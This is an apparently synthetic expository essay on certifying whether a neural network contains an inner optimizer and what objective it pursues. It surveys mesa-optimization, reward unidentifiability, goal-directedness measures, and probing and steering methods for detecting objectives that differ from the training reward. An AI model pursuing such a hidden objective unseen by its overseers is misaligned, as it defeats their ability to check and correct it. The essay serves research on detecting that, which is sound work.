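# Certifying an Inner Optimizer: What Evidence from Inside a Neural Network Would Show That It Pursues an Objective, and Which One

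## What an inner optimizer is and what certifying one would mean

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Its input is a list of numbers, which passes through a series of layers that multiply and add the numbers and apply simple nonlinear functions to them. The output may be a label, the next word of a text or a move in a game. Training sets the weights; nobody writes them by hand. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (Hanada, 2026) gives the example of a network that tells photographs of cats from photographs of dogs. The network has to turn a colour image of 100 by 100 pixels, represented as 30,000 numbers, into a 0 for a dog or a 1 for a cat. The designer chooses a cost function that is large when the answers are wrong, and training adjusts the weights to make it small. The usual method is gradient descent. For each weight, the computer works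 out whether a slight increase would raise or lower the cost, moves the weight a little in the direction that lowers it, and repeats this over many examples. In reinforcement learning, where a network acts in a game or some other environment, the same procedure adjusts the weights to increase a reward instead. Either signal may be called the training reward, and it determines how training changes the weights.

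Gradient descent is thus a search for something that scores well. In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) asked what follows if the network this search produces also performs a search. They define an optimizer as a system that searches internally through a space of options (outputs, policies, plans, strategies) for those that score high on some objective function explicitly represented within the system. Gradient descent fits this definition, with settings of the weights as its options and the training reward as its objective. A program that compares possible plans fits too. Most trained networks, such as the cat and dog classifier, probably do not, but a network could in principle. The game-playing system TreeQN, for instance, runs a tree search over imagined future states. Its designers built that in, but Hubinger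 and colleagues point out that a sufficiently flexible network might learn a similar procedure without being designed to.

*Risks from Learned Optimization* calls the training process the base optimizer and its criterion the base objective. A network that is itself an optimizer is a mesa-optimizer (from a Greek word for "below", as the opposite of "meta"), and the criterion by which it picks among its own options is its mesa-objective. Inner optimizer and pursued objective are plainer names for these. The paper uses "mesa-optimizer" to mean only that the algorithm the network runs is an optimization algorithm, and warns against reading the term as a small agent that has emerged inside the network.

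Why would training produce such a thing? Simple rules suffice for tic-tac-toe, and a network that plays it perfectly has no need of search. In Go or chess the positions are too many and too varied for ready-made responses. Hubinger and colleagues put the point in a small model. Suppose an environment contains *N* kinds of situation, each of which needs its own policy, and measure optimization in bits, where one bit halves the set of remaining candidates. Training has *P* bits to spend. Producing a network that can do *x* bits of searching by itself, each time it runs, costs *f*(*x*) of them. The rest goes into ready-made responses and has to stretch over all *N* situations, so each situation receives

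(*P* − *f*(*x*)) / *N* + *x*.

If *f* grows ever more steeply and *P* is large enough to cover *f*(*x*), this sum is greatest where *f*′(*x*) = *N*. The best amount of search to leave to the network therefore increases with the variety of the environment. The paper presents this only as a toy model and notes that a penalty on running time would favor leaving less search to the network.

The worry about such a network is that training has no direct hold on its objective. Hubinger and colleagues write the relation in two lines, with *θ* for the weights and *π* for the policy, that is, the way the network acts:

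*θ*\* = arg max over *θ* of E[*O*base(*π*θ)], where *π*θ = arg max over *π* of E[*O*mesa(*π* | *θ*)].

Training compares policies by the base objective. The mesa-objective affects this comparison only through the policy it produces, so gradient descent does not favour either of two objectives that lead to the same behaviour in training. Suppose that pressing a button always turns on a lamp ten seconds later, that nothing else turns it on, and that the reward depends on the lamp. A network that maximises button presses and one that maximises lamplight will both press the button as often as they can. The ten-second delay before each reward could in principle reveal that the reward depends on the lamp, but training selects networks by their behaviour, which is the same for both.

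### Why the definition looks inside

Hubinger and colleagues define an optimizer by the algorithm a system runs, not by its behaviour. Their example is a bottle cap, which keeps water in a bottle very effectively but is not an optimizer, because it runs no search and represents no objective. The person who designed it did the optimizing, by searching through possible designs for one that would hold water.

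The bottle cap example comes from Filan's blog post *Bottle Caps Aren't Optimisers*, where he credits it to Abram Demski. Filan was criticizing definitions on which a system optimizes a quantity if that quantity is much higher than it would be without the system, or with something random in its place. A bottle cap passes that test for water retention. He concedes that a definition could exclude the cap because "rigid object of a certain shape" describes it more simply than "optimizer of water retention" does, so he turns to a harder case, his own liver. The liver is complicated, and without it he would be dead and his bank balance much lower, but it is not optimizing his bank balance. Later, in *Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization*, Filan argued that the same test also excludes real optimizers. He adapted a kind of thought experiment that philosophers use about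 moral responsibility, in which someone acts freely although a hidden backup would have forced the same act. If a real optimizer has a backup that would bring about the same result in its absence, removing the optimizer changes nothing, so it fails the test even though it was optimizing.

Another reason to define an optimizer by its internal structure applies more directly to neural networks. In an interview with Filan on the podcast AXRP, Hubinger contrasted his definition with the philosopher Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, on which a system has a goal if treating it as having one predicts its behaviour well. He argued that a network that searches for options that serve an objective can behave exactly like a network that follows a set of heuristics, or rules of thumb, on the training data. In new situations the two may behave very differently. Filan objected that gradient descent selects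 mostly on behaviour, so behaviour ought to be easier to predict. Hubinger answered that selecting on behaviour cannot distinguish between networks that already behave alike in training. Which one training produces depends on the method's inductive bias, its tendency to favour some internal structures over others, and reasoning about that bias requires some idea of what an optimizer looks like inside. His answer seems right for a network's first encounter with a new situation, which is the case that matters here.

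The paper that proposes this definition acknowledges that there is "no general and precise definition" of an optimizer. It says that this, together with how little anyone can learn from a network's internals, makes it hard to evaluate whether a given model is one. The lack of a precise definition is a bigger problem for formal verification, the field that proves properties of programs, because a proof needs an exact statement of what to prove. The paper also assumes, without claiming to have shown it, that search goes with coherent objectives. When Filan later reviewed his own post, he knew of no definition that would let someone inspect a system and determine whether it was an optimizer. Researchers still disagree about how closely a computation must resemble textbook search, as the case of a Sokoban-playing network will show.

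### Looser notions of having a goal

Many researchers work with weaker notions, and what an investigator has to find depends heavily on which one they use. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, discuss a definition by MacDermott and colleagues on which a decision is goal-directed towards some utility function to the extent that assuming it optimizes that function predicts it well. A mouse that heads for the cheese from wherever it starts scores high, and one that wanders at random gets the minimum score. An investigator needs a candidate goal, a model of the environment and a record of choices, but no evidence from inside the mouse. Rajcic and Søgaard find cases that are hard to judge by this definition. If every path leads into a black hole, wandering at random and pursuing black holes look the same, and whether the mouse counts as goal-directed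 depends on how the modeller sets up the problem.

Everitt and colleagues first measure what a system is able to do and then ask how fully it uses those abilities for a given task. This requires separate tests of the component skills. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of criteria for agents, includes a looser scale from Chiappetta and Mahari's evaluation of intentionality. Its score for "purpose" runs from 0, for purely reactive behaviour, through 1, for a system that can restate a goal but drops it easily, up to 3, for one that keeps to a goal through distractions. An investigator can assign these scores from transcripts, without looking inside the network. Xu and Rivera train a classifier on the internal states of networks that learned from sparse or from dense rewards, on the view that sparse rewards go with goal-directedness. A positive result from such a classifier shows that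 a network resembles those trained on sparse rewards, but it does not identify an objective or a search.

The definition by Hubinger and colleagues requires the weights and running computation of one particular network to contain both a criterion and a process that generates options, compares them by that criterion and selects among them. Good prediction requires much less than this, but an optimizer need not be competent. A chess program that looks only one move ahead is an optimizer even though it plays terribly, and a behavioural score might fail to identify it as one.

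### Three claims and four pieces of evidence

Certifying an inner optimizer would mean producing evidence strong enough to rule out other explanations of what a network does. The phrase covers three separate claims: that an inner optimizer is present, that its objective is some particular X, and that X differs from the training reward. An investigator might show that a network runs a search without being able to tell how the search scores its options. The third claim concerns only what Hubinger and colleagues call the inner alignment problem, the gap between the pursued objective and the training reward. They treat the gap between the training reward and what the designers intended as a separate problem, outer alignment, because a network can pursue its training reward faithfully and still do something nobody wanted.

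The claim about content, that the objective is X, has to be tested against alternatives to X. Rajcic and Søgaard ask whether a mouse is after this piece of cheese, any cheese, or relief from hunger. They see no general way to separate a goal from a slightly more detailed version of it, and they conclude that goal-directedness cannot be measured objectively. Even if that conclusion is too strong, evidence can single out X only from the alternatives someone tested, so a certificate should name them. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, state that no established method exists for reliably attributing goals to agentic systems.

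Four kinds of finding could make up a certificate, and each has a rival explanation to exclude.

1. A located representation of the objective: some identifiable part of the network's internal state that encodes what the network is after. The rival is a bundle of heuristics, which could produce the same behaviour with no target written down anywhere. The finding weakens that rival without finishing it off, because a rule such as "if the target is to the left, go left" also reads a target and involves no search.

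2. A search mechanism that consults the representation. Here the rival is an idle representation. Networks encode many things that play no part in a given decision, and a network that has learned to predict its reward will probably carry information about where the reward lies, whether or not its choices depend on it. The investigator has to show options being generated, scores that depend on the located objective, and a choice that follows the scores.

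3. Interventions that change the outcome pursued. Someone who pushes on a network's internal state can often make it turn left, which shows control over a turn. If the edit had replaced the objective, the network would make its way to the new target from many starting points, going round walls that the experimenter never mentioned. It would use the same search as before. Single actions that change under pressure do not amount to that.

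4. Divergence off-distribution, meaning in situations unlike those of training. The rival is plain incompetence. Hubinger's example on AXRP is a network trained on small mazes with a green arrow at the exit, which then faces large mazes with the arrow somewhere in the middle. It may get lost, go to the exit, or go to the arrow. Only the last, done efficiently and repeatedly, suggests an objective other than the one the designers rewarded. Arghal and colleagues saw how easily difficulty muddies this: their agent, built on the language model GPT-OSS-20B, chose fewer optimal moves as its grids grew larger and fuller of obstacles, although its task was the same throughout.

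Roughly, the first two kinds of evidence mostly help show whether an optimizer is present, the interventions help show what its objective is, and the divergence helps show how X differs from the training reward. Divergence alone is weak evidence of an optimizer, because a network of heuristics can also go astray in new situations. Certifying that a network contains no inner optimizer is harder, since a search process may be there even if nobody has found it.

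### The tools for looking inside

All of this depends on a small set of techniques, which *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) surveys in detail. The summary below covers only the minimum.

A network's weights are numbers set during training, and they stay the same for every input. Its activations are the numbers it computes while turning a particular input into an output. A representation of the current task's goal would normally appear in the activations, because it changes with the task, while the machinery that uses it would be in the weights. A single unit of the network, called a neuron, often responds to several unrelated things, so researchers tend to look for meaning in directions in activation space, which are patterns spread over many neurons.

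A probe is a small classifier that predicts one piece of information from a network's activations. If *h* is the list of activations at some layer, a simple probe computes σ(*w*·*h* + *b*), where σ converts the result into a probability and an experimenter has fitted *w* and *b* to labelled examples ("target on the left", "target not on the left"). High accuracy on new examples shows that the activations contain the information, but not that the network uses it, so accuracy alone cannot distinguish a live representation from an idle one.

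Probes suit an investigator who already has a candidate objective. When nobody intended the objective, the investigator more likely doesn't know what to look for, and can use a sparse autoencoder instead. A sparse autoencoder learns a large dictionary *D* of directions, called features, and approximates each set of activations as *h* ≈ *Dz*, where *z* is a list of coefficients that are nearly all zero. In the basic version, training minimises the error ‖*h* − *Dz*‖² plus a penalty on the size of the coefficients. People, or other models, then label each feature by looking at the inputs on which it is active. A feature that seems to mean "starts with S" may be inactive on the word "short" because a more specific feature covers that case. Barez and colleagues also report that often fewer than half of the features reappear when someone repeats the training from a different random start. A feature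 labelled "wants reward" could therefore miss some cases of wanting reward, and could fail to reappear after retraining.

Ablation removes a component or direction from a network to see how its behaviour changes. The experimenter may set a component's output to zero or, for a direction *v* of length one, replace the activations *h* with *h* − (*h*·*v*)*v*. If a behaviour disappears, what was removed was necessary for it, at least on those inputs. If the behaviour survives, the result is less conclusive, because other parts of a network sometimes compensate for a missing one. Steering instead replaces *h* with *h* + α*v*, where α sets the strength, to test whether more of *v* is sufficient to produce the behaviour.

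For features from a sparse autoencoder, Barez and colleagues want both of these tests and a third, for specificity, which checks whether an intervention affects only the labelled concept or others as well. Even a direction that does well on all three may be only part of what produces the behaviour. Researchers have found a single direction that steers language models towards or away from refusing a request, and Barez and colleagues caution that other structures may carry refusal too. Likewise, a vector that reliably shifts what a network pursues may not be the only place where the network represents its objective, which could be spread across several structures.

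## What behaviour and formal theory can identify

Looking inside a network takes a great deal of work, so it matters how much an observer could learn about its objective from its behaviour alone. Economists asked the same question about people much earlier. Their theory of revealed preference infers what people want from what they choose, assuming that they choose rationally. The corresponding problem in machine learning is inverse reinforcement learning, which means inferring a reward from a policy. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out the complete set of rewards for which a given policy is optimal. This set is usually large, a difficulty they called degeneracy.

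The condition for belonging to the set is short enough to write down. The environment consists of states, such as the squares of a grid, and in each state the agent picks an action that moves it to another state with some probability. A discount *γ*, between 0 and 1, makes a reward count for less the later it comes. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, restate the condition for rewards that depend only on the state. If the list *R* gives the reward of each state, a policy *π* is optimal exactly when, for every action *a*,

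(*P*π − *P*a)(*I* − *γP*π)⁻¹*R* ≥ 0.

Here the matrices *P*π and *P*a give the probabilities of moving between states under the policy and under action *a*, and *I* is the identity matrix. The product (*I* − *γP*π)⁻¹*R* lists the total discounted reward the policy collects from each state onwards. So the condition requires the policy's next step to lead, on average, to states at least as good as those any other action leads to.

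A reward of zero everywhere is consistent with any observed behaviour, because it makes all actions equally good. To get round this, Ng and Russell prefer rewards that are small or zero in most states and under which the observed actions beat the alternatives by a wide margin. This rule of thumb picks a convenient candidate, but not necessarily the right one.

### A corridor with two rewards

Part of the ambiguity has an exact form, called potential shaping. Give every state *s* a number Φ(*s*), its potential, with zero for any state that ends the episode. Then replace the reward *R* for moving from *s* to *s*′ with

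*R*′ = *R* + *γ*Φ(*s*′) − Φ(*s*).

In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) credit Ng and colleagues (1999) with showing that this change does not alter which policies are optimal, whatever the environment.

An agent moves along a corridor of three squares, A, B and C, with a discount factor of 0.9. At A it can stay or go to B, and at B it can stay or go to A or C. Entering C gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode, and every other move gives 0. The potential is 5 at B and 0 at A and C.

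| Move | Original reward | Shaping term | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay at A | 0 | 0.9 × 0 − 0 = 0 | 0 |
| A to B | 0 | 0.9 × 5 − 0 = 4.5 | 4.5 |
| B to A | 0 | 0.9 × 0 − 5 = −5 | −5 |
| Stay at B | 0 | 0.9 × 5 − 5 = −0.5 | −0.5 |
| B to C | 1 | 0.9 × 0 − 5 = −5 | −4 |

Walking straight from A to C is worth 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 under the original reward and 4.5 + 0.9 × (−4) = 0.9 under the shaped reward. Under the original reward, an agent at B gets 1 for going on to C, 0.9 for waiting one step first, and 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 for going back to A before returning the same way. Under the shaped reward, the same options are worth −4, −0.5 + 0.9 × (−4) = −4.1, and −5 + 0.9 × 0.9 = −4.19. Shaping lowers the value of each option at B by 5, so their order and the gaps between them don't change. The best policy under either reward is to go right at every step.

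The loss is the same for every route because the shaping terms cancel. Each move adds the potential of the square it enters, and the next move subtracts the same amount after discounting, so only the starting square's potential remains. This works only if the shaping covers every move. If the return from B to A stayed at 0, the agent could move back and forth between them and collect 4.5 on every second step, which is worth 4.5 / (1 − 0.81), or about 23.7, and it would never enter C.

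The agent behaves like one heading for C, but someone who saw only the shaped rewards for the two moves to the right might think that it likes B and dislikes C.

### Which ambiguity matters

The ambiguity between the original and the shaped reward persists however many environments the observer tries. If the observer adds walls or doors to the corridor and shapes the new moves with the same potential, the two rewards still lead to the same actions. This ambiguity is harmless because a certificate doesn't need to distinguish descriptions that predict the same behaviour in every environment. Multiplying all rewards by a positive number is also harmless. The original and shaped rewards are only sure to lead to the same actions if the discount stays fixed. An agent with a discount of 0.5 and the shaped rewards above would walk to B and stay there, for a total reward of −0.5 / (1 − 0.5) = −1,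 because entering C gives a reward of −4. With the original reward it would still go to C.

Behaviour in a new environment can, however, separate objectives that agree only in training, like the button presses and the lamplight. Suppose C is green and is the only green square the agent can reach in training. One agent gets a reward of 1 for entering C, and another gets 1 for entering any green square. In the training corridor the two rewards are identical for every possible move. Now suppose a door on the left of A opens to a new green square, D, which also ends the episode. The agent rewarded for C still walks right, for a value of 0.9, while the agent rewarded for green goes left and gets 1 at once. Later experiments in which training did not distinguish between two goals follow this pattern.

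Optimal behaviour leaves the reward less determined than this. Skalse and colleagues prove that a policy which sometimes takes each of the equally good best actions, and never any other, determines the reward only up to optimality-preserving transformations. These allow any rewards for which we can assign a number Ψ(*s*) to each state so that the immediate reward plus the discounted Ψ of the next state averages exactly Ψ(*s*) for the best actions and less, by any amount, for all the others. In the corridor, staying at A could carry a reward of −100, and an optimal agent's behaviour would not reveal this until a locked door made going right impossible, because the agent never stays at A.

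Agents that make mistakes can reveal more. If an agent picks worse actions less often the worse they are, according to a known formula, the frequency of each mistake shows how bad it is under the agent's reward. Skalse and colleagues show that such a policy determines the reward except for potential shaping and a change they call S′-redistribution, which is possible when the reward depends on where a move ends up and the outcome is uncertain. Suppose an action leads to either of two squares with equal probability. Rewards of 1 and 1 average the same as 10 and −8, or 100 and −98, and only the average matters in that environment. In a new environment where the action always leads to the first square, these three possibilities give rewards of 1, 10 and 100.

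Their Theorem 4.2 generalises this. Wherever the transition probabilities differ between training and deployment, any choice of average values in deployment is matched by some reward that is equivalent in training. This holds even for an observer who knows the exact value of every action in training, so it matters for attempts to read values out of a network. The theorem depends on letting rewards vary with the square the agent arrives in, because S′-redistribution changes nothing when rewards depend only on the state and action.

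### Agents of unknown rationality

All of this assumes that the observer knows how the agent turns its reward into actions, whether perfectly or with a known pattern of error. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) drop this assumption in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They study how to learn human preferences, but a trained network is also an agent whose competence nobody knows in advance. They describe an agent by a pair (*p*, *R*), where *R* is the reward and the planner *p* is the process that converts a reward into a policy, including any biases and errors. A pair fits the observed policy *π* if *p*(*R*) = *π*.

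Without assumptions about the planner, which maps a reward to a policy, every reward is compatible with every policy *π*, because the planner could be one that outputs *π* whatever reward it receives. Better behavioural data cannot help, because the argument already assumes that the observer knows the policy perfectly.

Choosing the simplest pair, as scientists do with rival theories, does not rule out absurd ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that produces the pair, and they find that three absurd pairs are the simplest or close to it. In the corridor these would be an agent with no preferences that goes right regardless, an agent that gets 1 for each step right and looks only one step ahead, and an agent that gets −1 for each step right and always picks the worst option. Any pair that fits must contain enough information to produce the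 policy, and each absurd pair needs only a few lines of code beyond the policy, so it can be at most slightly longer than its competitors. A sensible pair (*p*, *R*) is also about as simple as (−*p*, −*R*), which has the opposite reward and a planner that minimises it.

The paper acknowledges weaknesses in its argument. Program length depends on the programming language, so the results hold only for languages that are "reasonable" in a sense the paper defines. Its claim that the sensible account of a human being is much more complex than the absurd ones is a conjecture, supported by evidence such as the variation between cultures in what people regard as rational. The paper concludes that an observer needs assumptions about what counts as a plausible reward or a nearly rational planner, and that observing behaviour cannot supply them. It adds that people must already share such assumptions,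 since they often agree about each other's motives.

A neural network's planner is not hidden in the way a human subject's is, because anyone with the weights has the entire process that converts inputs into actions, even if nobody yet understands it. An agent that looks one step ahead for a reward attached to its own habits and an agent that compares routes to C may behave identically, but they run different computations. The twin with the minimising planner also stops being much of a problem, because the network does the same thing whether its criterion is written as a reward to maximise or a cost to minimise.

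### What an observer can learn by choosing the environments

If the agent is optimal, an observer can learn much more about its reward by experimenting. Amin and Singh distinguish representational unidentifiability, the harmless ambiguity of units and constants, from experimental unidentifiability, in which behaviour in one environment fits two rewards that behaviour in another would distinguish. In one of their mazes, an agent always walks to a square x. It may care only about x, or it may also get a smaller reward at a square y that lies on some of the shortest paths to x. Its behaviour in a maze with different walls shows that y matters too, and another maze shows that it chooses y when y is within 4 steps and x is at least 11 away.

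They then suppose that the observer can set the moves between states at will, and give a two-stage method. First, the observer pairs off the states and lets the agent either stay in its state or swap to the partner. An optimal agent ends up in the better of the two. One environment can test every pair at once, so each round halves the candidates for the best state, and the same procedure finds the worst. In the second stage, the agent in every other state chooses between staying for ever and a gamble that leads to the worst state with probability α and to the best with probability 1 − α. The observer repeatedly halves the range of α until the agent is close to indifferent, which gives the state's reward on a scale from worst to best. The number of environments grows only with log(*d*/ε), for *d* states and a precision of ε. A world of 100 states would need around 21 environments for a precision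 of 0.01, with seven to find the best state, seven to find the worst and seven to place the rest.

Using a single environment gives far worse results. In a test on 10 by 10 grids, where the largest reward was 10, Amin and Singh tried a standard single-environment method with many mazes and settings. Even the best attempt got some square's reward wrong by more than 5.

The result assumes full observability, optimal pursuit of a utility, perfect generalisation to new environments and an observer free to design those environments. Arghal and colleagues think these assumptions are unlikely to hold for agents built on language models. Perfect generalisation seems the hardest to accept here. The method determines an agent's reward assuming that the agent is an optimizer and remains competent in unfamiliar mazes, and both assumptions are in question for a trained network.

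### When the objective is known and the beliefs are not

An observer who knows an agent's objective and has watched its behaviour may still be unable to predict what it will do. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, consider an agent that maximises a known, measurable outcome according to its internal model of the world. They assume the agent is "grounded", meaning that it is right about the effects of each of its decisions in the training environment. They then ask what an observer can predict about its choices once something in the environment changes.

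Bellot and colleagues give the example of a medical system that chooses between two treatments, 0 and 1, to bring about a good outcome *Y*, which also depends on blood pressure, *Z*. In training, 40% of patients have *Z* = 1. Of the patients who get treatment 0, 20% have both *Z* = 1 and the good outcome, and for treatment 1 the figure is 40%. The system is then used on patients who all take a second drug that fixes *Z* at 1. Nobody has seen how the other 60% of patients respond at that blood pressure, so the system could expect a success rate anywhere from 0.2 to 0.8 for treatment 0, and from 0.4 to 1 for treatment 1. Bellot and colleagues write out two internal models that agree on every observation in training. One gives treatment 1 a success rate of 0.8 and treatment 0 a rate of 0.2, while the other gives treatment 0 a rate of 0.8 and treatment 1 a rate of 0.4. An observer cannot tell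 which model the system has.

Their first theorem turns this into a test. In the simplest case, with a yes-or-no outcome and no other inputs, an observer can rule out decision *d*\* after a change that fixes *Z* at *z* if and only if some other decision *d* satisfies

P*d*(*Y* = 1, *z*) > P*d*\*(*Y* = 1, *z*) + 1 − P*d*\*(*z*).

The left side is the worst that *d* could do and the right side is the best that *d*\* could do. For the medical system, 0.4 does not exceed 0.8 and 0.2 does not exceed 1, so neither treatment can be ruled out. The test is more likely to give an answer if the new condition was common in training, because the unseen share is then smaller. An answer amounts to a guarantee about a situation nobody has tried, which improves safety if the excluded decision is dangerous.

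The same theorem makes it harder to infer an odd objective from odd behaviour. Suppose the medical system gives treatment 0 to patients on the second drug when treatment 1 is better. It might be pursuing something other than *Y*, or it might equally be pursuing *Y* with a mistaken picture of those patients. Odd behaviour off-distribution therefore cannot show that X differs from the training reward without evidence about what the network takes the situation to be.

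### Measuring how goal-directed a system is

The predictive definition of goal-directedness, with its mouse and cheese, has a more modest aim: to ask how strongly behaviour points to a given goal at all. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, turn it into a quantity called maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG. For a policy *π*, a utility function *U* and decisions *D*,

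MEG*U*(*π*) = max over *π*′ in Π*U* of E*π*[ Σ*D* ( log *π*′(*D* | Pa*D*) − log(1/|dom(*D*)|) ) ].

Pa*D* is the information on which a decision depends, and |dom(*D*)| is the number of options. For each achievable level of expected utility, the set Π*U* contains the most random policy that achieves it. These policies model agents that pursue *U* at every level of competence and whose behaviour has no other regularities. The formula takes the score of the policy that best predicts the observed choices and subtracts the score of a predictor that guesses at random.

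In their worked example, a mouse sees cheese on its left or right and goes towards it 80% of the time. With a utility of 1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it, the best model in Π*U* also goes towards the cheese 80% of the time. Its average log-probability (with natural logarithms) is 0.8 log 0.8 + 0.2 log 0.2 = −0.50. Random guessing scores log ½ = −0.69, so MEG is 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese has a MEG of 0 − (−0.69) = 0.69, the maximum for a single choice between two options. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese gets the same score, because MEG reflects how unlikely the performance is to be an accident, whether it is good or bad.

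MEG is zero for anything the system cannot influence and does not change when the utility is rescaled. When the goal is unknown, MEG can be maximised over a whole class of utilities. MacDermott and colleagues tried both versions in a small grid world with a cliff, widening the goal region from one square to four. The score for the true reward fell because more policies now did well by chance. The score over all candidate utilities stayed high because the agent always headed for the nearest goal squares, which looks like a strong preference for those squares. The measure was therefore higher for a narrower goal than the one the agent was optimising. MEG also cannot distinguish an agent rewarded for C from one rewarded for green squares, since it depends only on behaviour in the environment at hand.

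### How much the observer contributes

The choice of variables can decide the result of a goal-directedness measurement. MacDermott and colleagues point out that, if the class of utilities is rich enough, every deterministic policy is maximally goal-directed towards its own actions, so measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it outputs would tell us little. If the chosen variables leave out the one a system really pursues, the score may be misleadingly low.

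Rajcic and Søgaard argue against objective measurement partly because the result depends on modelling choices. On their view, a goal-directedness score describes how well a modelling framework fits a system. Besides the problem of goals that differ only in detail, they argue that the causal diagrams behind MEG assume a single agent whose utility does not depend on what other agents decide. If a second mouse in the maze competes for the same cheese, each mouse's best move depends on the other's. The modeller then has to use game theory and make assumptions about what each mouse knows and whether they cooperate. The attributed goal will depend on those assumptions too, and the computation grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions.

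For example, Arghal and colleagues placed a key that opened nothing in some of their grid-world agent's mazes. The agent picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its suboptimal moves took it towards the key. When two equally short routes led to the exit and one passed over a useless key, it collected the key in 67.3% of runs. The agent may have a weak goal of collecting keys, or the key may merely distract it. An observer who includes "holding the key" among the target variables will probably find some goal-directedness towards it, but will find only errors if that variable is left out.

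Evidence from inside the network may settle some of these choices. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that if researchers could reverse-engineer the algorithm a network has learned, they might identify which variables it is directed towards in a way that still holds when the environment changes. Whether the activations track the key, and whether the network uses that information to choose its moves as it uses information about the exit, do not depend on the observer's diagram.

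Rajcic and Søgaard doubt that internal evidence can identify a system's goal, partly because different mechanisms may implement the same goal, even within one system. They also trained up to 1,000 small linear networks, each on one of two classification tasks, then trained further classifiers to tell from the raw weights which task a network had learned. Both linear and nonlinear classifiers performed at chance. They infer that goals are not directly encoded, though they allow that their choice of classifiers may be to blame. The experiment seems weak evidence about inner optimizers, because the networks classified data points rather than acting in an environment, and the classifiers took weights rather than activations as input. Internal evidence can still be ambiguous, since several mechanistic explanations can fit one network. But Rajcic and Søgaard are open to the position that measures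 of goal-directedness remain useful, provided that researchers state the assumptions behind them.

They also give the example of a mouse that learns to search for cheese but is aware only of looking for something yellow, which they take to show that a goal need not lie wholly inside the agent. For certification, the example is a reason to look inside the agent, because an investigator would need to know the mouse's internal state to predict how it will respond to a yellow sponge.

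## Reading goal information out of a network with probes

To predict how the mouse will respond to a yellow sponge, an investigator needs to read its internal state. With a neural network, the usual first step is to train a probe. Probes take little compute to train and often score highly, but a high score is weaker evidence than it seems.

### What a probe's score measures

An investigator could test whether a maze-running network represents where the cheese is by fitting a probe on its activations from a thousand mazes and scoring the probe on new ones. The network's weights stay fixed.

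Accuracy is a poor score when one answer is much more common than the others. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) probes a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets, for the direction in which it would next push a box off each square. For many squares the right answer is "never". If that held for 90% of squares, a probe that always answered "never" would be 90% accurate without reading anything from the network. The paper therefore reports the macro F1 score. For each possible answer, F1 combines precision (how often the probe is right when it gives that answer) with recall (how many of the true cases it catches), and the macro score averages F1 over the answers. In the 90% example, the probe that always answers "never" gets an F1 of 0.95 for "never" and 0 for each of the four directions, so its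 macro F1 is 0.19.

The score also needs a baseline. Write *X* for the network's input, *Y* for the position of the cheese and *f*(*X*) for the activations at some layer. A basic theorem of information theory, the data processing inequality, states that

*I*(*f*(*X*); *Y*) ≤ *I*(*X*; *Y*),

where *I* is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about the other. So the activations cannot contain anything about the cheese that was not already in the picture of the maze. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016), by Alain and Bengio, makes this point about image classifiers. Their deeper layers hold no more information than the earlier ones, yet linear probes do better on them, because the network has put the information into a more useful form. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) compares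 a plain text with its encrypted version. Both carry the same information about any label we might want to predict, but predicting it from the plain text is much easier.

A probe measures how easily a certain kind of classifier can extract a piece of information from a network's activations, and the natural baseline is the same kind of probe trained on the raw input. In Sokoban, probes on the activations far outperformed this baseline, which suggests that the network had already computed much of what is needed to predict its own moves. *Can we change the goals of a toy RL agent?* describes probes that accurately predicted an agent's next goals in Craftax, a game resembling Minecraft, but probes on the raw observation were also accurate.

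Other controls guard against a probe that computes the answer itself instead of reading it from the network. A large enough probe could learn to solve the maze, so investigators usually prefer small ones. They can also train the same probe on random labels. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) explains that a probe on a language model may score well by memorising which words have which label. A probe that learns random labels just as easily is probably memorising. Investigators can also train the probe on an untrained network of the same design, because some information passes through any network whatever its weights.

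### Looking for an objective in a maze network

Colognese (2023), in *High-level interpretability*, used probes to look for objectives directly. He defines an internal objective as the criterion that an agent's action-selection mechanism uses to choose actions that lead to its target outcome. This definition covers more than the objectives of inner optimizers, since the mechanism may be an explicit search, a set of heuristics or a mixture. For example, the ideal temperature stored in a thermostat is an internal objective. Finding an internal objective would therefore not establish that a network searches.

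The long-term aim is a list of properties that all objectives have and nothing else does, so that an overseer could scan a network for them. Colognese starts with two properties. An objective should contain variables that closely track features of the input related to the target, such as the position of the cheese, and the network should use those variables to select actions.

To test this, Colognese took two trained maze networks from earlier research and an untrained one of the same design. One had trained on mazes with the cheese anywhere in a 15 by 15 region, and it goes to the cheese fairly reliably even in larger mazes. The other had trained with the cheese always in the top-right corner, and it heads there even when the cheese is elsewhere. Colognese trained probes on about 1,500 maze images to predict where the cheese was. One type of probe predicted, for each point in a layer's grid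 of activations, whether the cheese was there, and random guessing would score 0.5.

In the middle and later layers, the cheese's position was easier to decode from the cheese-seeking network than from the other two. Probes on the untrained network still scored above 0.5, probably because its layers preserve the layout of the image and some connections carry the image forward almost unchanged. In a further test with a red gem added to the mazes, probes could find the cheese and the mouse in the later layers of the cheese-seeking network, but they found the gem about as badly as in an untrained network. The gem was also harder to detect in the raw image, so part of the difference may be unrelated to objectives.

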